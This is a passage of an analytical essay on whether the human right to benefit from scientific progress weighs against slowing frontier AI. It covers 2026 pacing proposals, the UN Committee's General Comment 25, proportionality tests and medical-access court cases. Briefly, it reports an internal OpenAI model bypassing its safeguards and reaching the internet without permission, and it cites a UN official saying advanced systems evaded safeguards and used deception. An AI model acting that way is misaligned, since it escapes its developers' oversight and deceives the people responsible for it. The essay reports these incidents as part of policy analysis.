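# The right to benefit from scientific progress as an argument against slowing AI

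## What is the right to benefit from scientific progress, and how is it used against slowing AI?

The right to benefit from scientific progress is a human right that appears in two of the founding documents of international human rights law. The first is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948. Under Article 27(1), everyone "has the right freely … to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The second is a United Nations treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which came into force in January 1976. In Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant, the states that join it recognise the right of everyone "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Lawyers usually call this "the right to science".

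The documents differ in legal force. The Declaration is not a treaty, although many commentators now hold that it has become customary law, which binds states through their settled practice whether or not they have signed anything. Yu (2025) reports that view in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* and contrasts the Declaration with the Covenant, which binds the states that ratify it. Neither clause addresses how fast science should move.

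According to Yu, the people who wrote Article 27 had in mind the abuse of science during the Second World War and the conscripted scientists and engineers of Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia. They were not worried about the speed of scientific progress. John Humphrey, who ran the UN's human rights division, included the clause in his first draft, inspired by an article of the American Declaration on the Rights and Duties of Man. For decades afterwards, almost nobody did anything with it. Yu thinks it has arguably received less interpretive attention than any other right in the Universal Declaration. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, published interpretations of the neighbouring rights in 2006 and 2009 but did not interpret this one until April 2020, in *General comment No. 25* (2020).

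As Porsdam and Porsdam Mann set out the text in *The Right to Science*, the same article also protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific work, so the people who want the benefits and the people who produce them both have a claim under it. Much of the legal writing is about the tension between these claims. When Yu applies the right to COVID-19 and to generative AI, the possible obstacle to people getting the benefits is intellectual property, such as patents and copyright. In the argument against slowing AI, the obstacle is deliberate delay, and there is far less law about that.

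### Rights and the duties that match them

A right of the kind at issue here is a claim against somebody. If Ana has a right that her doctor keep her records secret, the doctor owes her a duty to do so, and a doctor who gossips about them wrongs her. Many good things are not owed to anyone. A cure for Ana's illness would be good for her, but unless some person or institution owes her the discovery, she is unlucky rather than wronged if it doesn't come. So anyone who asserts such a right has to be able to say who owes the duty and what it requires.

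The other party's duty can be negative or positive. A negative duty is a duty not to interfere, which can require very little. Ana's neighbour meets it by leaving her insulin alone, and can meet it towards everyone at once by staying at home. A positive duty is a duty to provide or assist, so somebody has to buy the insulin and bring it to her. Positive duties take money and effort, and they tend to go unmet unless a specific person or body is responsible for them. Most people also judge breaches of negative duties more harshly. Stealing the insulin seems worse than failing to donate it, even if Ana ends up equally ill.

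To infringe a right is to do what it forbids or fail to do what it demands, and this can be justified. An ambulance driver who cuts across a farmer's field to reach a dying man infringes the farmer's property right but, all things considered, does the right thing. Philosophers often reserve the word "violation" for an infringement that nothing justifies. Even if a policy infringes somebody's right, then, its defenders can still argue that the infringement is justified.

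Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into three kinds: to respect, protect and fulfil a right. *The Human Right to Science* (2022), a research paper on putting this right into practice, uses the same division. To respect the right, a government must not interfere with it. It fails in this duty if it bars its citizens from a safe and effective vaccine for no good reason. To protect the right, it must stop others from interfering, for instance by acting against a private hospital that refuses a treatment to patients of one religion. To fulfil the right, it must ensure that people who would otherwise go without get access, for instance by paying for vaccine doses and running clinics.

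The duty to respect is negative, the duty to fulfill is positive, and the duty to protect is partly both, since the state has to act but only against interference. Which duty a complaint about slowing AI relies on depends on who slowed it. A law that forbids companies to train a new model is the state's own act, so a complaint against it would start from the duty to respect. If a company shelves its own model, the state has not acted, and a patient who blamed the government would have to argue that it should have stepped in. The duty to protect can also support people who favor slowing AI, since a government that lets a firm sell a pacemaker it knows to be faulty has failed to protect the patients.

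### What slowing AI means in 2026

Here, "slowing AI" means any deliberate delay or restriction of AI development or release, whoever imposes it. The 2026 proposals vary so widely that an objection to one may not apply to another.

One of the mildest proposals about slowing AI is the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher count. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable models, and automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories wanted the means to slow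 down if the need arises, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, went much further in the same month, proposing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios he wanted the development to take perhaps a decade rather than a year.

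Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) takes a position between the two. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down, and in September he called for all of them to improve their models more slowly. He argued that if this gave developers an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

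The companies had also begun to delay their own work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, the first long stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wanted Congress to set that wait at 60 to 90 days and to let the government temporarily halt development on safety grounds. Yet his accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable",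 partly because of AI's "great benefits".

Some thought this was too little. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's position, which was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, goes furthest. The statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, has more than 50,000 signatories, who want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

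"Slowing AI" can mean a six-week delay at one company or a worldwide ban with no end date. Proposals commonly target the next generation of the most capable models, rather than the software that hospitals already use.

### The argument

A blunt popular argument against slowing AI predates these proposals. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published a manifesto in praise of technology. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that the Senate majority leader listened to him and that he was due at the senator's next AI forum.

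Fortune (2023) gave two brief replies to Andreessen's argument. It doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow medical or scientific AI, and it said that AI could, just as theoretically, kill people too. The first reply is now somewhat weaker, because current proposals would slow general-purpose models, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If those cures are to come from the same models, slowing the models slows the cures, even though nobody set out to slow medicine. The second reply is as strong as it was, so anyone making a serious version of Andreessen's argument has to address both the lives AI could save and the lives it could take.

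Such a version needs five premises:

1. People have a right to the benefits of scientific progress.
2. AI will produce large benefits of that kind, cures and prosperity above all.
3. Slowing AI withholds those benefits from people who would otherwise have had them.
4. Withholding them infringes the right.
5. The infringement weighs as much as the safety claims on the other side, a safety claim being a person's claim that others not expose them to serious harm by developing or using AI.

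It follows that safety cannot justify slowing AI. The ambulance driver may cross the field because a life matters more than a strip of flattened wheat. If premise 5 is true, people who want to slow AI cannot point to anything that matters more than what slowing it would take away.

People for and against slowing AI mostly agree that its benefits will be large. Amodei himself writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing its help in finding treatments. All three sell AI, so their agreement is poor evidence of how large the benefits will be, but it does show that someone can fully accept the second premise and still want to slow down.

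The third premise, that slowing AI withholds its benefits, is more contested. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world may need extra time to realise AI's potential, since an AI system that escaped human control could destroy the cures along with everything else. On this view, a slowdown delays the benefits but makes them more likely. That may well be right for humanity as a whole, or for a healthy child, but a later cure does not help someone with a year to live. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years after his death. The premise can therefore be true for some people and false for others under the same policy.

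The fourth premise is that the loss is a wrong, which a count of deaths can't establish alone. People often lose out from policies that breach no duty to them, as when a café loses its morning trade because the council moves a bus stop. Murder breaches the gravest negative duty, so by using the word, Andreessen assumes that slowing AI is something done *to* the people who die. Someone who thinks society ought to provide new medicine would be alleging a failure of a positive duty. On most people's moral views, that is a weaker complaint, even though the deaths are the same.

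The phrase "as much as" could mean that one person's claim to a cure is as strong as one person's claim not to be put in danger, or that all the claims on one side together equal all those on the other. The argument needs the second meaning, which doesn't follow from the first. Even if the two kinds of claim were exactly equal person for person, slowing AI might be right because the danger extends to everyone alive, or wrong because the danger is remote and the cures are close.

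### A legal argument and a moral one

These five lines can be read as a legal argument or a moral one. In the legal argument, the right is the one in Article 15(1)(b), the duties fall on states that have ratified the Covenant, and the treaty's interpreters decide what counts as an infringement and what can excuse it. In the moral argument, the right would exist even without the Covenant, and it could bind companies and individual engineers as much as governments. Andreessen's sentence belongs entirely to the moral argument, because it is an accusation of wrongdoing that cites no law.

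People easily confuse the legal and moral arguments because both use the word "right", but either can fail without the other. A country that never ratified the Covenant could halt all frontier training for ten years without breaking any duty under Article 15, whatever it may owe morally to citizens who died waiting. Anthropic's six-week delay also broke no duty under the treaty, because a company is not a party to it. Conversely, the moral argument would fail if nobody had a moral claim to inventions that do not exist yet. Even then, a government that had ratified the Covenant would still be accountable under it if, for no reason, it forbade its clinics to use a diagnostic program already in service.

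## What does Article 15 require of a government that restricts a technology?

A government that has joined the Covenant may restrict a technology, including AI, if it can justify the restriction. The standard for justifying it depends on one clause of the treaty and the Committee's reading of that clause in General Comment 25. The Comment is authoritative but not binding, so a government can argue for a different reading, though it would start at a disadvantage. The drafting history from the 1940s matters less, but it shows what kind of restriction the drafters feared.

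### What the drafters feared

The American states adopted the American Declaration in Bogotá seven months before the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An article in the American Declaration gave every person a right to take part in the benefits of intellectual progress, "especially scientific discoveries", and inspired a similar clause in Article 27 of the UN declaration. Yu recounts two disputes that arose as UN delegates drafted that clause, both of which bear on restrictions.

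Alexei Pavlov, the Soviet delegate, wanted the text to require that science serve progress, democracy and international peace. This was understandable so soon after a war in which states had conscripted scientists. The other delegates rejected the proposal because they feared that governments would use it to stifle research and make political restrictions on science look legitimate. A government that halts AI research for the good of humanity is therefore doing something that the drafters had considered and distrusted. But they refused only to make the whole right conditional on good purposes, which leaves room for a specific restriction that a government can defend on specific grounds.

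The delegates also had to settle who holds the right. At one stage the draft omitted the word "benefits" and left only a right to share in scientific advancement, which would have done little for people who aren't scientists. Guy Pérez Cisneros, the Cuban delegate, pointed out that not everyone has the talent to contribute to science, and he persuaded the others to restore the word by a unanimous vote. As a result, a machine-learning researcher and a patient who has never heard of machine learning can both complain about a restriction on AI. The researcher loses a freedom he already has, while the patient loses access to a product, and if nobody has made that product yet, it isn't obvious that she has lost anything.

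Interest in the right began to grow only in the late 2000s, when UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, organised expert meetings that led to the 2009 Venice statement on what the right covers. Farida Shaheed, the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, reported on it in 2012. The Committee still had hardly any state practice to build on when it wrote General Comment 25. A government lawyer advising on AI today works largely from that document, which the Committee finished more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

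### What the right contains

Paragraph 8 of the United Nations' General Comment 25 defines "benefits" broadly. The word covers the material results of research, such as vaccines and fertilisers, as well as scientific knowledge and the role of science in forming critical and responsible citizens. An AI model and a drug that chemists found with it would both be material results.

The strongest text for opponents of slowing AI is paragraph 16, where the Committee defines availability as meaning "that scientific progress is actually taking place" and says states should use their own resources, and coordinate what others do, to ensure it. The Committee sets no speed for that progress, though paragraph 16 read alone could make any deliberate delay look suspect. It accepts in paragraph 23 that states may realise the right progressively, and in paragraph 85 that they have a wide margin of discretion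 in choosing how. If a country's laboratories train next year's model a year late, scientific progress is still taking place there. To conclude from a duty to ensure progress that AI must advance as fast as companies can take it, one needs a further premise that the Committee doesn't supply.

Under paragraph 17, accessibility means that everyone should have equal access to the applications of science, particularly those they need to enjoy other rights, and to information about the risks and benefits. This affects how a state may restrict a technology more than whether it may do so. If a government withdrew an AI diagnostic tool from public hospitals but let private ones keep it, patients in the public hospitals would have a good complaint even if the tool was dangerous.

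In paragraph 18, the Committee treats regulation as part of the right, not only as an exception to it. It does so under the heading of quality, which includes regulation and certification, as necessary, to ensure that people develop and apply science responsibly. A licensing scheme for AI models can therefore be one way a state delivers the right, as a medicines regulator can. The Committee also ties quality to the most advanced and generally accepted science "available at the time". A patient can use that standard to complain that her hospital relies on outdated software when it could have something better, but not that better software would exist by now if a laboratory had trained a model sooner.

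Article 15 carries a strong presumption against retrogressive measures, meaning state actions that reduce people's existing enjoyment of the right. The Committee's examples in paragraph 24 include scrapping programmes that the development of science depends on and changing the law in ways that reduce international collaboration. If a state cannot avoid such a measure, it must show that the measure is necessary and proportionate, lift it as soon as it can, keep disadvantaged groups from bearing a disproportionate share of the burden, and leave the core of the right intact. Refugees could invoke the presumption against a law that switched off the translation software in their clinic, but not against one that stopped a company from training a better version, because they would still have the existing software. The company's researchers could invoke it against the second law, because that law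 would reduce what they are allowed to do.

The core obligations are those that the Committee lists in paragraph 52 and expects states to meet as a priority. Several concern restrictions, but most of these have a qualifier. For example, states must eliminate laws that "unjustifiably" limit access to science and remove limits on research that are incompatible with Article 4 of the Covenant. These qualified obligations cannot settle an argument about slowing AI, because the two sides disagree about whether the restriction is justified. States must also ensure access to the applications of science that are critical to the right to health and other Covenant rights, and this obligation has no such qualifier. A government that took working cancer-screening software away from its hospitals would find it hard to defend doing so under this obligation.

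The Committee discusses AI by name in paragraphs 72 to 76. It says AI could raise productivity enormously, but could also cause unemployment and discrimination by algorithms. It tells states to expand the benefits of new technologies while reducing the risks, but not what to do when the only way to reduce the risk is to delay the benefit. Its specific recommendations are more useful. It calls for global regulation, because differing national rules would leave gaps. It also wants states to ensure that people can explain the decisions of autonomous systems and hold someone accountable for them, and to pass laws requiring large technology companies to check whether their products harm human rights. The paragraphs do not address AI systems that escape their developers' control.

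In paragraph 81, the Committee counts "dangerous technologies, such as autonomous weapons based on artificial intelligence" among the most acute risks to the world, alongside climate change and nuclear weapons. It says states should promote multilateral agreements to prevent these risks or lessen their effects. So a government that negotiates a treaty to slow the most dangerous kinds of AI development can claim to be carrying out the Covenant. Whether frontier models belong on the Committee's list is a factual question, and people who think the danger is remote will say they don't.

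### The limits built into the right

Article 4 of the Covenant is its general clause on limitations. On the Committee's reading in paragraph 21, a restriction on the right to science has to meet five conditions:

1. The state has laid it down in law.
2. Its purpose is to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It is compatible with the nature of the right, which for the Committee means at least that the core obligations survive.
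4. No other means reasonably capable of achieving the purpose would restrict economic, social and cultural rights less.
5. The burdens on people's enjoyment of the right do not outweigh the benefits of the restriction.

The fourth and fifth conditions make up what lawyers call proportionality. They come from the Committee, not the text of the treaty, so a government that wanted an easier test would challenge them first.

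How hard the test is to pass depends on what the state restricts. The Committee readily accepts limits on applications, which states can use to ensure that products are safe and of good quality. It also accepts that limits on the research process can be necessary, particularly when the research affects human beings. But in paragraph 22 it places a "strict burden of justification" on any limit on the content of research. Regulators could fairly easily justify keeping an untested pacemaker off the market, but would find it very hard to justify forbidding scientists to study how the heart conducts electricity.

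The Comment's closest parallel to a ban on AI research is its treatment of illegal drugs. International conventions restrict research on certain substances classified as harmful and medically worthless. In paragraph 68, the Committee objects that some of these classifications had too little scientific support, and it gives the example of cannabis, for which there is credible evidence of use against certain epilepsies. It treats the prohibition of research on such substances as a limitation of the right to science that has to meet Article 4, and it tells states to revise their policies regularly. A state that restricted AI under a treaty would therefore still have to meet the Article 4 test, since the drug rules come from treaties too. A restriction that was reasonable when a government adopted it can also stop being reasonable as the evidence changes, so a halt without a review date is hard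 to justify.

Governments that restrict frontier AI will seldom have proof of the danger. The Committee applies the precautionary principle to such cases. Under paragraph 56, when an action may lead to unacceptable harm, a state should act to avoid or reduce that harm even without full scientific certainty. Harm is unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate thought for the rights of those affected. An AI system that escaped human control and could not be shut down would probably meet all four conditions.

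The Committee then qualifies this. In paragraph 57 it says that the precautionary principle applies more broadly to the use of scientific results than to research, which states may limit only as Article 4 allows, and that the principle "should not hinder and prevent scientific progress, which is beneficial for humanity". The more sensible reading is that precaution should not block the progress that does benefit people. If the last clause meant that progress is always beneficial, the principle could never justify slowing any science, and the Committee plainly doesn't think that, because its next sentence calls for the principle to address risks to health and the environment. The more sensible reading doesn't help much with AI, because the two sides disagree about which progress benefits people.

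In controversial cases, the Committee says governments should disclose a technology's risks and potential so that society can decide, through open deliberation, whether the risks are acceptable. Paragraph 10 also says that everyone has a right to take part in decisions about the direction of scientific progress. People who invoke the right to science against slowing AI rarely mention this right to take part. If it covers the direction of AI research, it presumably also covers whether some of that research should wait.

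Samantha Besson, an international lawyer, holds that the right gives states duties to anticipate the benefits of science as well as its risks. If she is right, a government that studied how AI might go wrong but not how a delay would harm patients would have met only some of its duties, as would one that subsidised data centres without studying the dangers. A duty to anticipate a benefit is much weaker than a duty to produce it by a certain date. A health ministry could forecast the cures that a halt would postpone, publish the forecast, and still choose the halt.

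### Is training a frontier model research?

Because the Committee treats research and applications so differently, much depends on which of them the training of a frontier model is.

There is a decent argument that a proprietary AI model is an application of science. Paragraph 4 of the Committee's General Comment 25 adopts UNESCO's definition of science as an organised attempt to discover how things work through objective study, with validation "through sharing of findings and data and through peer review". Training a model by secret methods and selling access to it fits this definition badly. It fits much better with UNESCO's definition of technology as knowledge that relates directly to producing or improving goods and services.

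Training a larger model is partly an experiment, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it is trained. In paragraphs 13 and 14 of the Comment, the Committee protects researchers' freedom to choose their aims and methods, and it extends the freedom to develop science to institutions as well as individuals. It also accepts that businesses carry out a significant proportion of the world's research. A chemist's work is still science when the motive is commercial, and it is hard to see why a machine-learning engineer's work should be treated differently.

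Frontier training is probably both method and content, so it may be more useful to look at what a given rule would restrict. A cap on the computing power used for one model limits a method, because researchers could still ask any question and publish any answer. A ban on investigating how AI systems could improve themselves limits content, so the strict burden would apply to it. The Committee's remarks about research that affects human beings were about study participants, whose dignity and consent need protection. The reason for protecting them seems to apply at least as well to people whom an escaped AI system might harm, since those people never agreed to take part in anything.

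But this distinction between method and content does not always hold. Some questions about very large models can only be answered by training such models, so a cap on the method is also a cap on the content. A careful government would prepare its case as though the strict burden applied.

### A two-year halt on the largest models

Suppose a parliament passes a law that requires a licence to train a general-purpose AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and bars the regulator from issuing any licences for two years. Companies may keep running and selling their existing models, and systems built for medical use are exempt.

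The halt has a basis in law if the statute states the threshold clearly enough for a company to tell whether a planned training run exceeds it. A minister who got the same result by privately phoning three chief executives would not meet this condition, however good her reasons were.

Protecting people from serious harm is also a proper aim. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September 2026 that the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security were all at risk, and that recent events had shown advanced systems getting around safeguards and using deception. In the same statement, he acknowledged that billions of people already benefit from AI. His view would make it hard to argue that safety is not a matter of general welfare, though it doesn't prove that a halt is necessary.

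The government's stated aim could still be a pretext. *A Duty to Protect from Science*, a paper on restricting research for security reasons, describes how the United States, under its "China Initiative", arbitrarily surveilled and maliciously prosecuted many Chinese academics, attributing illegal motives to them because of their ethnicity or heritage. If the regulator waived the halt for a favoured national company, or enforced it mainly against laboratories with foreign staff, a court would have reason to doubt that safety was the real purpose, and the restriction would be close to what the delegates of 1948 feared.

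The halt does well on core obligations, mainly because it does not restrict existing products. Hospitals can keep using their software, and universities can keep studying smaller models. But the medical exemption gives patients very little if developers of medical AI mostly build on general models, which the halt freezes. How far medical progress depends on the next general model is disputed, and the government would have to investigate this before relying on the exemption. Even if the dependence is strong, the obligation is to ensure access to critical applications, which is hard to apply to applications that do not yet exist.

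The condition that the halt is most likely to fail is that the government should choose the least restrictive means. Regulators could instead test each model before its release, or make companies monitor what their models do and report incidents. Parliament could also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, as Amodei has suggested. Critics of the halt would say that any of these measures interferes less with research. But under the Committee's wording, a milder measure counts against the halt only if it is reasonably capable of achieving the same aim, which depends on when the danger arises. A test before release would be enough, and a two-year halt excessive, if a model can do serious harm only once the public has it. But the test would come too late if a model can do serious harm while its developers are still training it or using it internally.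 The internal OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in September is some evidence that harm can arise before release, though it falls well short of showing that nothing milder than a halt would work.

The government then has to compare burdens and benefits, and the law provides almost no method for doing so. In an invented example, a halt delays by two years a drug that would save 10,000 people a year, so 20,000 people die who would have been saved. The halt also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by one in a thousand, which saves 100,000 lives on average, far more than the 20,000 lost to the delay. If the reduction is only one in ten thousand, the halt saves 10,000 lives on average, which is fewer than the delay takes. No scientist can currently measure that reduction to within a factor of ten, and the Committee doesn't say whether averages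 are the right basis for comparison. Yu makes a related criticism, although he is writing about intellectual property. He thinks that human rights are of limited use as trump cards and that lawyers need to develop different ways of balancing conflicting rights.

The halt takes away a freedom that researchers now have, so the government will probably also have to overcome the presumption against retrogressive measures. The two-year limit helps, but the Committee wants such measures to last only as long as necessary, so parliament should provide for ending the halt early if the evidence improves. It would also help to keep the country's scientists in contact with colleagues abroad, because the Committee gives reduced collaboration as an example of retrogression.

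A halt of this kind could therefore be lawful or unlawful under the Covenant, even with the same statutory wording, depending mostly on what the government can show about when the danger arises and how large it is. If the strict burden applies, the government has to show this itself. It could not justify the halt just by citing uncertain risk and the need for precaution, because the precautionary principle does not replace Article 4 for research. But Article 4 doesn't require certainty, and a government with documented incidents, expert assessments and a serious study of the alternatives would have a reasonable case.

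### A ban on all AI research

Now suppose that the parliament instead bans all research on AI, in universities, hospitals and companies, with no end date.

The ban might have the same honest aim as the halt, and parliament can put it into a statute. But "AI research" is so vague that a statistician might not know whether her work had become a crime. The more serious problem is that the freedom to do research is part of the right, and the ban removes it for an entire field. Hospitals could perhaps keep their diagnostic programs, but nobody could lawfully study why one misses tumours in younger women, or repair it. The ban plainly limits the content of research, so the strict burden applies. It is also retrogressive on almost any reading, because it closes existing programmes and ends collaboration with researchers abroad.

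A total ban also fails the least-restrictive-means requirement, since the two-year halt is a milder alternative. Most AI research has nothing to do with the largest models. Banning a doctoral student from training a small program to count malaria parasites in blood samples makes nobody safer. The government's only real answer would be that it cannot enforce anything narrower, for instance because small-scale research will soon teach people how to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. That would be a serious argument if it were true, but the government would need strong evidence for it and would have to explain why it could enforce a total ban any better.

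The prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute's signatories want lies between these two laws. Its narrow target helps it meet the requirement to use the least restrictive means. It has no end date, but it would end once there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Requiring public support fits the Committee's emphasis on public deliberation. Requiring scientific consensus is riskier, because a minority of scientists who never agree could make the prohibition permanent, and the Committee would allow it only for as long as it is necessary. A legislature could address this by requiring a new vote every few years.

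### The Committee since 2020

In General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promised to monitor constantly how new technologies, including AI, affect Covenant rights. It has produced little on AI since. It could have addressed AI in *General comment No. 27* (2025), on the environmental dimension of sustainable development, which it adopted at the session that UN Geneva (2025) summarised that September. In *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, Surasky dates the adoption to 6 November and complains that the Committee left AI out entirely, despite the energy and water that AI consumes and the mining that its hardware requires. He wants the Committee to issue guidance on these matters, in a new general comment if necessary. His complaint concerns AI's environmental costs and its use in environmental decisions, so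 that guidance would give states more grounds for regulating AI but would not address how fast AI should advance.

The Committee returned to the subject in February 2026. UN Geneva's *Opening of the 79th Session, Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2026) records that a speaker drew members' attention to a report on AI and creativity by the UN's independent expert on cultural rights. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026) reports that the members held "an initial reflection" on AI and economic, social and cultural rights. The general comment they were drafting was about armed conflict. They also disposed of 42 complaints from individuals, and every case they examined concerned housing.

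Other parts of the UN have moved faster. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes a report that Türk's office published in June 2026 on what states owe people at every stage of an AI system's life. The report centres on human rights due diligence. Three months later, Türk called for urgent global governance of AI and asked companies to strengthen their controls and share what they learn from safety incidents. His office influences governments, but the Committee interprets the Covenant and has yet to apply the Article 4 test to a restriction on AI.

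## Have courts upheld claims to a medical technology that the state restricts?

Courts have sided with people who wanted an existing treatment that doctors knew how to use. They have been less receptive to people who wanted an unproven drug or who complained that the state was holding up research. The five cases below all concern medicine, so they apply to slowing AI only by analogy, but one involves nearly the same complaint a patient might make about a halt on AI training.

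People have rarely invoked the right to science, as Treatment Action Group (2020) noted. In most of the cases, the claim rested on another right.

### Treatments that doctors were already using

By 2001 the South African government had chosen nevirapine for its programme to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies at birth, but it confined the drug to pilot sites. Doctors elsewhere in the public health service could not give it to pregnant patients who they thought needed it. The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, sued along with other associations, and the High Court in Pretoria found that the government had acted unreasonably.

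The government appealed to the Constitutional Court of South Africa and lost in July 2002 (*Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others*). It had wanted to learn from the pilot sites before going further. According to the Dullah Omar Institute's *Minister of Health and others v Treatment Action Campaign and others*, the judges held that research did not justify delaying a comprehensive programme, because mothers and children who could not reach the sites were missing a potentially life-saving treatment. They ordered the government to make the drug available in other public hospitals and clinics and to provide counsellors.

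The court decided this case under the right to health care in South Africa's constitution, not the right to science. ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* recounts that the judges refused a request, from one group that joined the case, to recognise a minimum core of care separate from the duties that depend on what the state can afford. The claimants won because the government's policy left out people whom it could reasonably have included.

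In Costa Rica, a court imposed the restriction. A 1995 government decree had allowed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for married couples, and 15 babies were born as a result before the constitutional chamber of the country's Supreme Court annulled it in March 2000. The chamber held that an embryo is a person from conception and that IVF exposed embryos to a disproportionate risk of death. Nine couples complained. The ruling had interrupted treatment for some of them, and several could not afford to go abroad for it.

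Claimants won in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Artavia Murillo et al. (“In Vitro Fertilization”) v. Costa Rica* (2012). The judges reasoned that the decision to have a biological child belongs to a person's private life, and that private life includes access to the medical technology needed to act on that decision. Citing Article 15 of the Covenant and its American equivalents, they concluded that the rights to private life and to found a family extend to benefiting from scientific progress. The court found violations of the rights to personal integrity, liberty, private life and family. It used the right to science to broaden the scope of those rights, but did not declare a separate violation of it.

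The judges then weighed the harm the ban did to the couples against the protection it gave embryos. They held that an embryo is not a person under the American Convention on Human Rights, and that the Convention's protection of life from conception begins only when the embryo implants in the uterus. They found the harm severe, since IVF was the only possible treatment for some of the couples, and the protection "very slight", because embryos also die in natural pregnancies and in artificial insemination, which Costa Rica allowed. One expert put embryo losses at around 30% in nature and 90% in IVF, while another denied that IVF itself caused embryos to die. The judges said it was not their job to decide which scientific theory was right, and that it was enough that embryos were lost in both natural pregnancies and IVF.

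The Costa Rican chamber had not banned IVF permanently, because it accepted that science might one day remove its objections. Twelve years later, clinics still could not perform IVF without some risk of losing an embryo, so the Inter-American judges treated the chamber's condition that no embryos be lost as a ban in practice. A halt on AI that ends only when somebody proves the next model perfectly safe could also become a ban in practice.

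The judges also did not require the couples to show that IVF would have given them a child, which nobody could have known. The state's interference with their choice of treatment was enough. Someone who is denied an existing technology may therefore not have to prove that it would have worked for them.

### Drugs that nobody had shown to work

In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs and Washington Legal Foundation*, decided in August 2007, the D.C. Circuit considered whether the U.S. Constitution gives terminally ill patients a right to experimental drugs that have passed only the first phase of testing. The Abigail Alliance sought access to these drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted. A drug at that stage is considered safe enough for limited trials on people, but nobody has established that it is safe and effective.

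In the Abigail Alliance case, a trial court rejected the claim in 2004. In May 2006 a divided panel of the appeals court upheld it for patients with no approved treatment left, but the full court reheard the case and rejected the claim by eight votes to two. FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) quotes the full court's finding that no such right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", the test American courts use for fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the docket on CertPool.

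Because no fundamental right was at stake, the government needed only a rational link between its policy and a legitimate aim. In a passage that Insure Reinsure quotes, Judge Thomas Griffith found that the policy met this test because it protected patients, "including the terminally ill, from potentially unsafe" drugs. The right to science played no part in this case either, since the claim was constitutional and the United States has never ratified the Covenant.

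The two dissenters thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority saw a claim to experimental drugs not yet found to be safe, while the dissenters saw "a right to save one's life". In a case about AI, a patient with a fatal disease can likewise say that she is claiming a right to save her life, and a government lawyer can reply that she is claiming a right to a model that no one has trained. Her description shows what she stands to lose, while the lawyer's shows what a judge would have to order, so it is not surprising that eight of the ten judges in the drug case preferred the narrower kind.

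### Research that might lead to a cure

Two of the cases arose from Italy's Law 40/2004, which bans experiments on human embryos and sets a penalty of two to six years in prison. Adelina Parrillo had five frozen embryos from IVF treatment in 2002. After her partner died the next year, she decided not to have them implanted. She asked to donate them to stem-cell research, but her clinic refused in 2011 because of the law.

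In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), Adelina Parrillo challenged Italy's ban on donating embryos to research before the European Court of Human Rights. She argued that the ban was illogical because Italy allowed abortion in the first three months of pregnancy and its laboratories worked with cell lines from embryos destroyed abroad. The court accepted that the ban interfered with her private life, because the embryos contained her genetic material and were in that sense part of her identity. It had already declared inadmissible her separate complaint that the ban restricted freedom of expression, which she said included scientific research. The case was therefore heard on the basis of her personal connection to the embryos rather than the value of the research.

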